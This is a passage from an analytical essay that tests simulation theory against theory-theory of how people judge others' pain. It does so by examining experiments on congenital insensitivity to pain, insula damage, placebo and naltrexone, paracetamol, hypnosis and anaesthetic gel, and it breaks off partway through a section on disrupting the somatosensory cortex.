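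People born unable to feel pain may also be able to draw on related experiences to imagine it. Because they can feel touch, they know what a strong sensation in one finger is like, and they know from grief what it is like for something to be unbearable, but they have never had the two experiences together. One man with the condition has felt something close to the sensory part of pain, a tingling that occurred only when something was about to damage his body. In his late teens he learned to protect himself by noticing it. He didn't find the tingling unpleasant, but he could try to imagine it becoming as bad as the worst news he has ever had. It is unclear whether this would tell him what pain is like, and knowing that would make no obvious difference to how well he rated the pain of a sprained ankle.

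People who can feel pain often face a less extreme version of this problem when they try to understand a pain they have never had. Commenting in Science News on Danziger's scans, the pain researcher Marco Loggia asks how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. A man who has had stomach cramps has more to draw on than someone who has never felt pain, but he too has to form an idea of menstrual pain from other things he has felt.

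These findings don't show how patients first acquire the concept of pain. The patients studied had spent years hearing from parents, doctors and friends what hurts, and they had more reason than most people to remember it, because pain wouldn't stop them from touching a hot kettle. Their normal ratings of described situations may therefore reflect unusually careful learning. To find out whether any of this knowledge is innate, researchers would have to test patients too young to have learned so much, for example by checking whether a three-year-old with the condition recognises pain in a crying playmate as well as other three-year-olds do.

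## Judging pain in patients who are hurt by a soft touch

People who can't feel pain have to judge a state they have never been in. Ordinary observers have a different difficulty when the person they are watching doesn't feel what they would feel themselves. In *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety invented an extreme case of this. They told volunteers about patients with a rare neurological disease who felt pain from the touch of a cotton bud but felt an injection only as a touch. They also described patients with tinnitus, a ringing in the ears, who felt needles and cotton buds as anyone else does.

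The volunteers lay in an fMRI scanner and looked at photographs of hands and upper arms, with a needle entering the skin or a cotton bud touching it. Before every 12 photographs, they read on a screen which kind of patient they were about to see, so the same needle could be painful for one patient and painless for another. They had to imagine vividly what the patient felt. After half of the photographs, they either rated the pain from 0 to 100 or decided whether a pained or neutral face matched what they had imagined. The researchers scanned 24 people, excluded one who seemed not to have followed the instructions, and analysed only the pictures of hands, which had produced stronger responses.

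The ratings closely followed the cover story. Participants rated a cotton bud touching a patient with the disease about as painful as a needle in a patient with tinnitus. But they rated painless injections in patients with the disease as more painful than equally painless touches of tinnitus patients. These injections also distressed them more and led to more mistakes about faces.

| Patient | Stimulus | What the observer would feel | What the patient feels | Wrong answers about the face |
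|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinnitus | Needle | Pain | Pain | 3.0% |
| Tinnitus | Cotton bud | Touch | Touch | 0.6% |
| Rare disease | Needle | Pain | Touch | 8.7% |
| Rare disease | Cotton bud | Touch | Pain | 2.7% |

The percentages come from few answers. Each person saw 15 hand pictures of each kind and responded to about half of them, so 8.7% is at most about 15 mistakes by the whole group. But the response times fit the same pattern. Participants took about 2.1 seconds to judge the face after a painless injection, and 1.6 or 1.7 seconds otherwise.

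### What the observer has to know

An observer who assumes that a patient with the disease feels what she would feel gets both stimuli wrong. She thinks the needle hurts him and misses the pain from the cotton bud. Imagining a needle in her own hand more vividly only makes the wrong answer more convincing. She needs to know that this patient has the disease and that it reverses the usual effects of needles and soft touches. In Bayesian terms, she must replace P(pain | event) with P(pain | event, patient), and she can at best use her own pain system to estimate the value for patients like herself.

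Simulationists have an account of how people allow for such differences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, I want to predict how an acquaintance will vote. I recall things he has said and how he dresses and eats, try to take on his outlook as an actor takes on a part, and see which candidate I would then choose. I also have to "quarantine" my own preferences so that they don't influence the result. But I can't take on a nerve disease by acting, as I might an outlook. The observer therefore needs some theory on either account, as she did for the numbed hand in the dispute over whether simulation collapses into theory.

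Once she has the theory, she could infer directly from it that the patient is in pain, because soft touches hurt people with his disease and a cotton bud is touching him. Or she could use the theory to decide what to simulate. When she saw the cotton bud, she would imagine a needle entering her own hand, let her pain system respond, and attribute the result to the patient.

She could use this simulation to judge how much the touch hurts, but not whether it hurts, because she has to know that already to choose something painful to imagine. The participants had learned that soft touches caused these patients pain, but they still had to rate the pain from 0 to 100. Their ratings were close to those for an ordinary injection, as one would expect if they had imagined an injection instead. But they may simply have reasoned that a disease that reverses the effects of two stimuli also swaps how much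 they hurt.

### Which results separate the two explanations

In observers, the front of the insula and parts of the cingulate responded to the painful touch much as they did to an ordinary injection. A corrected simulation would produce this response, but so would a direct inference followed by resonance, which is probably what happened when Singer's volunteers saw the signal that a loved one was in pain. Lamm and colleagues had also asked everyone to imagine the pain. They add that the insula and cingulate may respond when people are working out whether something hurts, whatever they conclude.

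Activity in the somatosensory cortex gives some evidence that participants did not fully replace the cotton bud with a needle in their imagination. The researchers had located each participant's hand area by touching the participant's hand. This area responded more to a needle in a tinnitus patient than to a cotton bud that caused just as much pain in a patient hurt by soft touch. If participants had imagined the needle in detail, the two responses might have been similar. But they may have simulated only the unpleasantness, or seeing a real needle may activate the hand area more than imagining one does.

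I think the mistakes are more informative. A simulationist would say the participants failed to keep their own aversion to needles out of the simulation. A theory-theorist can answer that they had two rules about needles, one learned over a lifetime and one learned that day, and sometimes applied the old one. Lamm and colleagues compare the task to experiments in which people have to replace a practised response with a new one.

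But people are at least as sure that cotton buds don't hurt as they are that needles do. If old rules interfered with new ones, the participants should also have underrated the pain of the soft touch, and there was no sign that they did. The interference appeared only where they had a strong response of their own to suppress. This slightly favours the view that the response itself affected their judgement. The evidence would be stronger with more than 23 participants, because a modest underrating could easily go undetected in such a small group. Even if the response did interfere, it need not be part of how people normally judge pain, just as noise can disrupt people's arithmetic without being part of how they add.

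The scans suggest how people suppressed the aversion. Painless injections produced more activity than painless touches in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people think about others unlike themselves, and in the right inferior frontal cortex, which helps to hold back practised responses. Activity in the inferior frontal region also became more closely linked to that in the insula and cingulate. Lamm and colleagues are inclined to conclude that this region was restraining the aversion, but their method can't show which region influenced which. They also used lenient statistical thresholds. The participants probably didn't just look away, because in an eye-tracking test, 23 other people looked at the painless injections for about as long as at the painless touches.

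The aversion doesn't seem to have been automatic either. In a separate scan, participants saw each needle or cotton bud for 0.8 seconds and looked for oddities such as a missing needle tip. The pain regions didn't respond. So the participants may have had to suppress a reaction that arose only when they thought about how the injection felt. This counts against the idea that merely seeing a needle triggers mirroring, which the observer then corrects.

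An easier version of the problem came up in *What Are You Feeling?* (Lamm, Nusbaum and colleagues, 2007), which used photographs of needle injections to study how the response depends on what observers attend to and how they appraise the situation. When people knew that the body part was numb, they too showed activity in regions for distinguishing themselves from others. But numbness only removes pain, while the invented disease also causes pain where the observer would feel none, so she can't judge correctly just by ignoring her own reaction.

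### Egocentric errors

Overrating the pain of an injection that doesn't hurt the patient is an egocentric error, and Goldman counts such errors as evidence for simulation. If I judge other people by simulating them in my own mind, I start from my own state, and correcting for our differences takes effort, so I will often correct too little. Another familiar egocentric error is the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to assume that others know what we know.

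This also gives simulationists an answer to Shaun Gallagher, who objected in 2007 that people differ too much for simulation to explain how well they understand one another. Simulationists reply that people see and reason in similar ways, and that they do often misjudge each other where they differ. Gallagher also argues in *Simulation trouble* that unconscious mirroring can't explain how I attribute to you a state different from my own. For example, an observer who feels aversion at the painless needle but still judges that the patient feels no pain must be using something besides mirroring, which Goldman's hybrid account allows.

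Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, describe another egocentric error. Researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large "REPENT" sign. Those who agreed thought 60% of other students would agree, while those who refused thought only 27% would. Short and Riggs treat this as very strong evidence for simulation. A theory-theorist could explain the result by saying that people use a rule that others are mostly like themselves, but Short and Riggs think simulation explains it more simply, because people who simulate others start from their own case.

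I don't think the evidence is as strong as that. A student who knows only her own answer has one piece of evidence about how students answer, and she can reasonably give it some weight. The child-scientist version of theory-theory likewise treats my own pains as some of my best evidence about pain. Someone who used such a theory would also tend to judge others by her own case, and would misjudge them when they were unusual.

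### Mistakes that one's own mind wouldn't make

In *Against simulation* (2005), Rebecca Saxe, who later worked with Bruneau on the story experiment, argues that other mistakes count against simulation. Her first example is an inner tube that slides down a spiral waterslide and drops into a pool. Many people think the tube will keep curving through the air after it leaves the slide. Someone who tested this with a scale model might also misjudge where the tube would land, but her errors would scatter around the right place, so errors that all go in one direction suggest a mistaken theory. Stich and Nichols first used this kind of argument in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, which treats theory and simulation as the only plausible accounts and as mutually exclusive.

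Saxe's clearest example is an experiment by Ted Ruffman with four-year-olds. A child and an adult sit in front of a dish of red and green beads and a dish of yellow ones. Both see someone move a bead from the red-and-green dish into a bag, but only the child knows that it is green. When asked what colour the adult thinks it is, most children say "red". If they had projected their own knowledge, they would have said "green", and if they had simulated the adult's ignorance correctly, they would have said that she didn't know. None of them said "yellow", so they weren't guessing. Saxe concludes that they used the false rule that someone who doesn't know gets it wrong.

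Adults expect other people to reason better than they do, which is why famous experiments in social psychology surprise us, but they can also be too cynical about others. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how responsible they were for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. People claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but expected their spouses to claim more credit and less blame.

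Simulationists usually reply that people put the wrong inputs into the simulation. For instance, I might forget that you haven't heard the news and simulate you as if you had. Saxe accepts this explanation for the curse of knowledge, but she asks why the inputs should be wrong in just the way that makes children say "red" or makes spouses too cynical. If a theory of mind chooses the inputs, simulation can accommodate all these errors, but the account is then a hybrid and loses the simplicity that made simulation attractive.

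Short and Riggs reply that observers often fail to simulate other people's biases because they aren't in the same emotional state. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, 26 of 40 participants obeyed orders to keep increasing what they thought were electric shocks, up to the strongest level. When 14 Yale students read a description of the experiment, none expected more than 3% of people to go that far. The students were calm and had no experimenter pressing them to continue, so imagining themselves in the experiment led them to the wrong prediction. Similarly, an observer who isn't frightened may leave out whatever fear adds to the pain of an injection.

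An experiment in which people received made-up scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones gives some support for this. They went on believing they were good or bad at the task after learning that the scores were false. People who watched through a one-way mirror kept the same beliefs about them, but students who only heard about the experiment mostly failed to predict that the beliefs would persist. However, hidden observers of Milgram's experiment were astonished by the obedience, even though they watched it knowing that the shocks were fake. The explanation is too easy to fit to any result until someone can say in advance how close an observer must be to share a bias.

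It works less well for the married couples, where Short and Riggs admit that the difference in emotion is harder to find. When Kruger and Gilovich asked undergraduates to predict the spouses' answers and explain their predictions, 83% mentioned that people try to make themselves look good. This sounds very much like a theory, though people may not accurately explain how they reached their own judgements.

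For the beads, Short and Riggs suggest that the child simulates the adult's ignorance by telling herself to ignore the fact that the bead is green. She then also suppresses "green" as a possible answer, which leaves "red". This is a good reply because it explains the direction of the error without assuming that the child follows a false rule that ignorant people get things wrong. Researchers could test the two explanations by letting the child answer "she doesn't know" without naming a colour. If the error comes from suppressing "green", she should then make it less often, but if she follows the false rule, she should still get the answer wrong. Adding blue beads to the dish would not separate the explanations, because both predict that she would choose red or blue.

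Saxe's argument is about beliefs and decisions, and she allows that mirroring may explain how we recognise some basic emotions. Extending her argument to pain would require examples of mistakes about pain that the observer's own pain system wouldn't produce. An insurance assessor, for example, might expect everyone claiming compensation to exaggerate. If the claimants described their pain accurately, the assessor's systematic error would come from a theory about claimants, much as the spouses' cynicism seems to come from a theory about spouses. The participants who overrated painless injections, by contrast, made a mistake that their own pain systems would produce.

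### Physicians who watch needles

Doctors who use needles every day know a lot about them and have a reason not to be upset by them. *Expertise Modulates the Perception of Pain in Others*, by Chou, Cheng and colleagues, compared 14 physicians who had practised acupuncture for at least two years with 14 people of similar age and education who had never practised it. Cheng and colleagues had published the comparison in 2007. In the scanner, both groups watched short animations of mouths, hands and feet being pricked by an acupuncture needle or touched by a cotton bud.

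The controls' insula and anterior cingulate responded more strongly to the needles than the physicians' did. The physicians showed more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the superior frontal gyrus. After the scan, the physicians also rated the pain as less intense and less unpleasant than the controls did, although the two groups scored similarly on empathy questionnaires.

Chou and colleagues conclude that the physicians had learned to inhibit their response so that it wouldn't interfere with their work. *Walking a fine line* (Newton, 2013) also describes doctors learning to blunt their emotional responses, which helps them treat patients objectively but, if taken too far, can make them seem callous. If the physicians rated the pain lower because they had suppressed their own response, that would support the claim that resonance helps cause attribution.

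But the physicians may have rated the pain lower because they knew more. They had put acupuncture needles into many patients and heard what it felt like, whereas the controls may have been thinking of injections. If so, the physicians responded less because they had already judged that the needle hurt only a little. Nobody compared the ratings with reports from the people being pricked, so the physicians may have been more accurate than the controls.

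Across all 28 people, higher pain ratings were associated with more activity in the insula and cingulate and less in the medial prefrontal cortex. This correlation adds little evidence, because the physicians as a group had lower ratings and weaker insula responses, which could produce such a correlation even if ratings and insula activity were unrelated within each group. Chou and colleagues also note that fMRI is too slow to show when the inhibition occurs.

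De Vignemont had used practitioners like these to argue that high-level mindreading can take over when mirroring is absent. Their lower ratings weaken that argument, because high-level mindreading may not have led to the same judgment as mirroring. But the ratings don't refute it, since physicians who know more about needles should judge differently from people who know less.

Years of practice may also explain why the acupuncturists seemed less troubled by needles than Lamm's participants, who had only just learned that needles didn't hurt certain patients. The participants' insulas still responded more to a painless injection than to a painless touch. It would help to show the acupuncturists an image of a finger caught in a car door. If they rated the pain lower than controls did, they would probably have blunted their response to pain in general. If they underrated only the needles, their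 knowledge of acupuncture would be the likelier explanation.

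## Brain damage, placebos and painkillers that weaken the observer's response

The acupuncturists' lower ratings could have come from their weaker response or from what they knew about needles. A painkiller avoids this problem because it can weaken an observer's response without teaching her anything about needles. If she takes one and then judges other people's pain to be milder, her weaker response is the most likely cause. Brain damage can also weaken the response, but it often harms other abilities. Such experiments test the claim that resonance causes attribution, and they give simulationists their best evidence.

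### Paired deficits

Goldman and Chandra Sripada set out the basic argument in *Simulationist models of face-based emotion recognition* (2005). They collected cases of people who had lost much of their capacity for one emotion and had also become bad at recognising it in faces. Disease had destroyed the amygdala on both sides of one woman's brain. She felt unusually little fear and had trouble recognising fear in faces. A man with damage to his insula and basal ganglia was less easily disgusted than other people and had trouble recognising disgust in faces.

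If one mechanism both produces disgust and recognises it in others, damage to that mechanism should impair both abilities. Theory-theorists think that people store their knowledge of disgust separately from the system that makes them feel it, so they have to explain a paired deficit by supposing that the damage affected both the knowledge and the system. The less likely that is, the more strongly the deficit counts against their view.

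Suppose, using invented numbers, that damage to a shared mechanism would impair recognition in 90% of the people who lost the feeling. If feeling and recognition instead depended on separate systems far apart in the brain, perhaps only 10% of those people would have both deficits, and finding both in a patient would favour the shared mechanism by nine to one. If the two systems were side by side, the figure might be 60%, and the same finding would favour the shared mechanism by only three to two.

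Scans give some reason to think that feeling disgust and seeing it in others share a mechanism. In an experiment by Wicker and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people watched videos of disgusted faces and later breathed in foul smells. The front of the left insula responded especially strongly to both. But the scans show average activity in one region, so, like the scans of felt and seen pain, they don't rule out separate neighbouring systems.

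Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reported, also in 2005, that the woman without an amygdala had trouble recognising fear because she hardly looked at people's eyes, which is where fear shows most. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear normally. The instruction hadn't given her back her own fear, so its absence can't have stopped her recognising fear in others. A paired deficit can therefore arise because damage changes what someone looks at.

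### Disgust in Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that destroys cells deep in the brain. Barlassina based his hybrid account partly on evidence from people with this disease, who can misjudge disgust from faces but still recognise it from other visual cues. Hillel Aviezer and colleagues found something similar in 2009, when they showed faces alone or as part of a body in an emotional scene. People with the Huntington's mutation misread the faces shown alone, but the scenes influenced their judgements as much as other people's.

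Suppose a man is holding a dirty nappy at arm's length. If people could attribute disgust only by simulating it, a woman with a damaged disgust system should find it as hard to tell that he is disgusted from the nappy as from his face. Goldman can't easily explain why she does better with the nappy by saying that she imagines holding it, because imagining that would use the same damaged system. Barlassina's conclusion that she relies on theory here seems right to me.

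His other conclusion, that people need simulation to recognise disgust in faces, is less secure. Reading faces is a difficult perceptual skill, and Huntington's disease may harm it directly. People with the disease often misread anger and fear too, and a general difficulty with faces would explain this at least as well as a damaged disgust system. The disease is therefore stronger evidence that people can attribute disgust without simulating it than that they normally recognise it in faces by simulation.

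The equivalent for pain would be an adult who lost the ability to feel pain and to recognise it in others at the same time. The people born without pain don't fit this description, because they judged pain in faces much as other people do and had trouble judging it in filmed accidents.

### Damage to the insula

Patients with damage to the front of the insula come closest to such a case. In *Anterior insular cortex is necessary for empathetic pain perception*, Xiaosi Gu and colleagues (2012) asked them to judge whether pictures showed people in pain. The patients made more mistakes and took longer than healthy people. Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex had no such difficulty.

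This is stronger evidence than a scan can give, because it shows that people are worse at judging pain when part of the brain is missing. But the patients could still judge pain, though more slowly and less accurately, so "necessary" in the title can only mean necessary for judging pain normally. There were also very few patients.

We can't tell from the experiment what the insula had been contributing. Pictures of injuries normally distract people from other tasks, but they distracted the patients with insula damage less. That could be because the patients no longer resonated, or equally because injuries no longer caught their attention, as Michael and Fardo's account would suggest. Someone who pays less attention to a picture will judge it more slowly and less well.

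Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported in 2016 on a man who had lost most of his insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides. He still felt pain. He said it hurt, grimaced, cried out and pulled away, and he sometimes seemed to suffer more than other people would. This is evidence against a simulationist reading of Gu's patients. If they judged other people's pain badly because they had lost the part of the brain that makes pain unpleasant, a man with much more extensive damage shouldn't have found his own pain so unpleasant.

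One could object that Feinstein's patient had fallen ill decades earlier, so other parts of his brain may have taken over, or that the insula might contribute something to pain that a person can lose while still suffering, such as a sense of how this pain compares with others. Still, nobody has shown a paired deficit for pain. Gu's patients judged other people's pain poorly, and Feinstein's patient felt his own pain fully, but a clear test would need to measure both abilities in the same people.

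The Conversation's *Why it hurts to see others suffer* states that patients with damage to pain-processing areas often become less able to feel empathy for pain. People can feel less empathy and still judge pain as well as before, as people with spinal injuries illustrate. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, 15 patients and 15 controls sorted pictures of a hand into painful ones, with a needle, and painless ones, with a cotton bud. Participants were right 96% of the time on average, though the task was too easy to reveal a modest loss of accuracy. The patients took longer than the controls to classify the painful pictures (942 milliseconds against 790). The patients, who all had chronic pain, also scored lower on an empathy questionnaire.

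### A pill that contains nothing

Placebo analgesia is a reduction in pain after someone takes an inactive substance that they believe to be a painkiller. In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) used it to test how reducing people's own pain affects their judgements of others. Of the 102 participants, 49 took a placebo pill and 53 took nothing. In the scanner, everyone received electric shocks and watched a second person seem to receive them. Participants rated how painful the shocks were for themselves and for the other person, and how unpleasant it was to watch.

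The experimenters told the placebo group that the other person had taken no medication. The group still rated her pain lower than the controls did, found it less unpleasant to watch, and showed weaker responses in the insula and cingulate.

Rütgen and colleagues give the size of each difference as Cohen's d:

d = (average of the controls − average of the placebo group) ÷ standard deviation

The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differ from one another. For the participants' own pain, d was 0.79. It was 0.52 for their ratings of the other person's pain, 0.44 for the unpleasantness of watching, and 0.40 for the brain's response to the other's pain. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.52 means the average person in the placebo group rated the other's pain lower than about 70%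 of the controls did, though the two groups' ratings would still overlap by about four fifths. With 102 people, the true value of that d could be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

Placebo painkillers work partly by releasing the body's own opioids, and the drug naltrexone blocks the receptors on which opioids act. Rütgen and colleagues therefore gave 50 more people the placebo treatment and then gave half of them naltrexone. The naltrexone group rated their own shocks as more painful than the rest did (d = 0.62). They also rated the other person's shocks as more painful (d = 0.70) and more unpleasant to watch (d = 0.63). Their ratings were similar to those of people who had never had a placebo.

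Earlier in the year, the same group had also demonstrated this by measuring electrical activity from the scalp. In *Reduction of Empathy for Pain by Placebo Analgesia*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) found that a placebo reduced both people's ratings and a brain wave associated with pain.

These experiments are good evidence that people's own pain influences how much pain they attribute to others. They don't yet show that this happens through simulation, because the participants also felt the shocks themselves. It is reasonable to treat your own experience of a shock as evidence of how much it hurts, as the child-scientist version of theory-theory allows. A participant on the placebo had found the shocks quite mild. She believed that she had taken a painkiller and the other person hadn't, but she didn't know how much stronger the shocks would have felt without it. If she underestimated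 the pill's effect, she would underestimate the other person's pain by inference alone.

Naltrexone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because restoring a participant's own pain restores both her evidence and her capacity to simulate. It would help to test her with an injury she hasn't experienced while taking the placebo, since the placebo can't have distorted her evidence about how much that injury hurts.

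### How a judgement can shift without depending on resonance

Even if the placebo did work by weakening simulation, it made people attribute somewhat less pain. Nobody failed to recognise that shocks hurt. To see what follows from such a shift, suppose that an observer combines her own response with what she knows:

rating = w × R + (1 − w) × K

Here R is the level of pain that her response suggests, K is the level that her knowledge suggests, and w is the weight she gives to her response, from 0 to 1. Suppose R and K are both 70 out of 100 and w is 0.5, so she rates the pain at 70. If a painkiller lowers R to 50, her rating falls to 60.

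Now suppose her response disappears altogether. If she takes its absence as a sign that nothing hurts, R is 0 and her rating drops to 35. If she realises that she has no response to go on, she can set w to 0 and rely on what she knows, which brings her rating back to 70. A weakened response may therefore mislead her more than a missing one would. Both outcomes are consistent with the drop from 70 to 60, so we can't work out from a placebo experiment how an observer without resonance would judge.

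The model also explains how resonance could be a cause of most people's judgements without being necessary for them. People born without pain have had all their lives to learn not to rely on resonance, whereas someone who took a pill an hour ago has had no practice and may not notice that their judgement needs correcting.

Gordon has a different argument that simulation is necessary, which experiments with painkillers couldn't test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argues that to see something as having a mind is to see it as another "I", which means seeing it as something whose place one could take in imagination. If he is right, an observer who couldn't simulate at all couldn't think of anyone as being in pain, however much she knew about injuries.

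The encyclopedia raises the question of whether she could still use a theory of people's internal states to predict and explain what they do. She might know that the stranger with the crushed finger is in a state that makes people shout and look for ice. Gordon could reply that she doesn't understand this state as the stranger's suffering. Whether she attributes pain to the stranger then depends on what the concept of pain includes. Rütgen's findings aren't relevant to this question, because a person whose shocks hurt less can still imagine being someone else.

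### Hypnosis and paracetamol

Braboszcz and colleagues used hypnosis to numb the right hands of people who had scored well on a test of how easily they could be hypnotised. An anaesthetist told them that the hand felt as if it had been in the snow for a long time, and then that it was a statue's hand, wrapped in bandages under a glove. Under hypnosis, they reported pain only at temperatures about 1.3°C higher than usual.

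Seventeen people had their brains scanned while they looked at photographs of hands in surgical settings, some being cut and some only near a scalpel. They had to press a button when they saw a left hand, and nobody mentioned pain or empathy. When they were in their normal state, their insula, amygdala and thalamus responded more to the painful pictures than to the painless ones. Under hypnosis, their pain regions showed no significant difference between the two kinds of picture.

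The experiment included a check on Michael and Fardo's suggestion that these regions respond to whatever attracts attention. Occasional, unexpected pictures of a different body part, shown unharmed, still activated the insula and cingulate during hypnosis. The participants were also as fast and accurate at the button task as before, so hypnosis hadn't simply made them inattentive. It may have made them calmer about anything unpleasant, though, and the experiment couldn't rule this out because it included no unpleasant pictures unrelated to pain.

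Braboszcz and colleagues didn't ask participants how much pain the people in the photographs were in, because they worried that questions would disturb the hypnosis. Several participants said afterwards that the pictures had upset them less, but a person can be less upset by a picture of a cut hand and still know that the hand hurts. The experiment shows that dulling one's own pain can dull resonance, but it didn't test attribution.

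Paracetamol (acetaminophen) is a better test in one way, because people can take it without knowing whether they have had the drug or a placebo. *From painkiller to empathy killer* (Mischkowski et al., 2016) reports two such experiments, with 80 and 114 students. Participants read about people's misfortunes, such as a knife cut down to the bone or the death of a father, and imagined another student hearing painfully loud noise. Those who had taken paracetamol rated the others' pain lower and felt less distress and concern. They also found the noise less unpleasant when they heard it themselves, and this statistically accounted for the drug's effect on empathy.

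The stories matter because readers had not experienced injuries such as a cut to the bone while on paracetamol, so they couldn't have misjudged how painful these injuries are from their own recent experience, as Rütgen's participants might have done with the shocks. This is about the strongest evidence there is for simulation, because the drug changed ratings of the other person's pain as well as the readers' own feelings, for injuries they had only read about.

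But it is doubtful that paracetamol acted on pain in particular. It also affected responses to a bereavement, and Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, mention later work that extended the finding to empathy for positive emotions. If the drug weakens people's responses to a stranger's good news as well as to his pain, it may dull their emotions in general or lead them to give more moderate ratings. Either effect would lower their ratings of pain even if they did not simulate it.

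Opioids seem to act more selectively. Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect*, tested whether a placebo painkiller also changes responses to unpleasant touch. It did, both when people were touched themselves and when they saw someone else touched. But the opioid blocker cancelled the placebo's effect only for pain. A placebo may therefore work in two ways, by making people expect everything to be less unpleasant and by releasing opioids that affect pain. The simulationist's argument depends on the second, since the first could lower someone's ratings through expectations alone.

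### One numb hand

If the passer-by judges the pain in a stranger's crushed finger by simulating an injury to her own, numbing her hand should affect her judgement. In *Another's pain in my brain* (Hartmann, Rütgen and colleagues, 2021), a medical student posing as the study doctor rubbed a gel into each participant's right hand and called it a powerful local anaesthetic. He put a "control" gel on the left. Neither gel contained anything active. The experimenters then gave shocks to both hands, secretly making them weaker on the right to convince participants that the gel was working.

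The researchers recruited 78 people and analysed the 45 who responded well to the gel and had usable data. These people rated equally intense shocks at 3.6 out of 8 on their right hand and 5.3 on their left, a much larger effect than the pill's. But they rated another person's pain the same whichever of her hands received the shock, and their brain responses didn't differ either.

The same 45 people also looked at photographs of everyday accidents to hands. The gap between their pain ratings for harmful and harmless pictures was 5.42 points for right hands and 5.38 for left hands. Hartmann and colleagues calculate that these ratings were about eight times more likely if numbing one hand has no effect on ratings for the matching hand than if it lowers them. The front of the insula responded slightly more to injured right hands than to left ones, although they had predicted the opposite.

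This is good evidence that people don't judge pain in a hand by consulting the sensory representation of their own corresponding hand. It fits de Vignemont and Jacob's view that observers share only the affective component. But one can explain the shock results without any sharing. A person with gel on one hand can feel with the other how much the shocks hurt without it, so she has good evidence of how much they hurt someone who has no gel. The people who took a pill had no untreated hand to compare with.

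The photographs also allow a rough version of the test that the pill experiments lacked, because the participants hadn't had any of these accidents while they were numb. Hartmann and colleagues compared their ratings with those of 38 people who had rated the same pictures online without a placebo. The placebo group found the pictures less unpleasant to look at, but thought that the injuries hurt just as much. This would be expected if the pill had lowered people's ratings of shocks by misleading them about how much shocks hurt. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two groups differed in age and only one lay in a scanner. In the task with shocks, there were also signs that the gel had lowered ratings of the other person's pain for both hands, which the simulationist can attribute to a general dulling of the affective response.

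### Replications up to 2026

The lower ratings of the other's pain have proved hard to reproduce, even for the Vienna group that first found them. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, compared 45 people on a placebo with 45 who had none. The placebo group put less physical effort into reducing another person's pain and, when offered the lowest level of help, chose to give it less often, but the two groups didn't differ in empathy. A study of this size would miss an effect as large as the original one on ratings between a fifth and a third of the time, so one failure isn't decisive.

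*ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia* (2021) reports much the same pattern. A placebo clearly reduced people's own pain and slightly reduced how unpleasant they found another's, but it didn't reliably lower their ratings of the other's pain. The effects on the brain also vary between studies. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* (2020) links the placebo to a weaker response in the back of the insula, whereas in Rütgen's experiment the change was in the front.

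In the newest experiment, *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tried to remove the influence of people's expectations. They gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in another, and told them that both pills improved the scanner's signal. Naltrexone blocks the body's natural painkillers, so Braunstein and colleagues expected it to increase people's pain and their empathy. Instead, people rated their own shocks as less painful on naltrexone. They also found it less unpleasant to watch someone else being shocked, but didn't rate the other person's pain reliably lower.

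| What weakened or restored the observer's pain | People | Own pain | Rating of the other's pain | Unpleasantness of watching | Brain response to the other's pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo pill | 102 | Lower (0.79) | Lower (0.52) | Lower (0.44) | Lower (0.40) |
| Naltrexone after a placebo | 50 | Higher (0.62) | Higher (0.70) | Higher (0.63) | Not scanned |
| Hypnosis, with pictures | 17 | Starts at a higher temperature | Not asked | Not asked | Lower |
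| Gel on one hand, with shocks | 45 | Lower in that hand | Same for both hands | Same for both hands | Same for both hands |
| Gel on one hand, with pictures | 45 | Lower in that hand | Same for both hands | Same for both hands | Higher in the insula for the matching hand |
| Naltrexone in disguise | 35 | Lower (0.43) | No reliable change (0.21 lower) | Lower (0.36) | No usable scans |

The numbers in brackets are values of Cohen's d.

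Braunstein and colleagues suggest that the earlier placebo experiments lowered ratings of the other's pain partly through beliefs. People who think they have taken a strong painkiller expect less pain, and may make the egocentric error of expecting the same for someone else. When people took the drug without that belief, it changed what they felt while they watched but not their judgement of the other's pain. Studies of alcohol and of psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin have mostly found the same pattern.

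If this is right, it considerably weakens the simulationist's case. It would mean that an observer can feel less distress without judging the other person's pain to be lower, and that the lower judgements in the placebo experiments came from something more like a mistaken theory.

The evidence isn't yet good enough to say so with confidence. Naltrexone had the opposite effect from the one predicted, which makes it hard to know what it did. It didn't change how long people could keep a hand in cold water. Its effect on ratings of their own pain wasn't reliably larger than its effect on ratings of the other person's, so it may have lowered both a little. The task was also so easy that participants could have judged the other person's pain without consulting their own feelings. They saw a face that was either relaxed or in pain, with a lightning symbol that was green for a harmless shock and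 red for a painful one.

Braunstein and colleagues say that other laboratories have yet to replicate the placebo findings, apart from the similar results with paracetamol. On the present evidence, dulling an observer's own pain fairly often makes other people's pain less unpleasant to watch, and less often makes it seem milder.

### Disturbing the hand area

Some researchers have interfered directly with the somatosensory cortex. In *The causal role of the somatosensory cortex in prosocial behaviour*, Selene Gallo and colleagues (2018) showed people films of a woman in pain. In some films she reacted with her hand after a slap, and in others only her face showed the pain. Viewers could give up money to reduce her pain, and they gave up more when she seemed to be in more pain.

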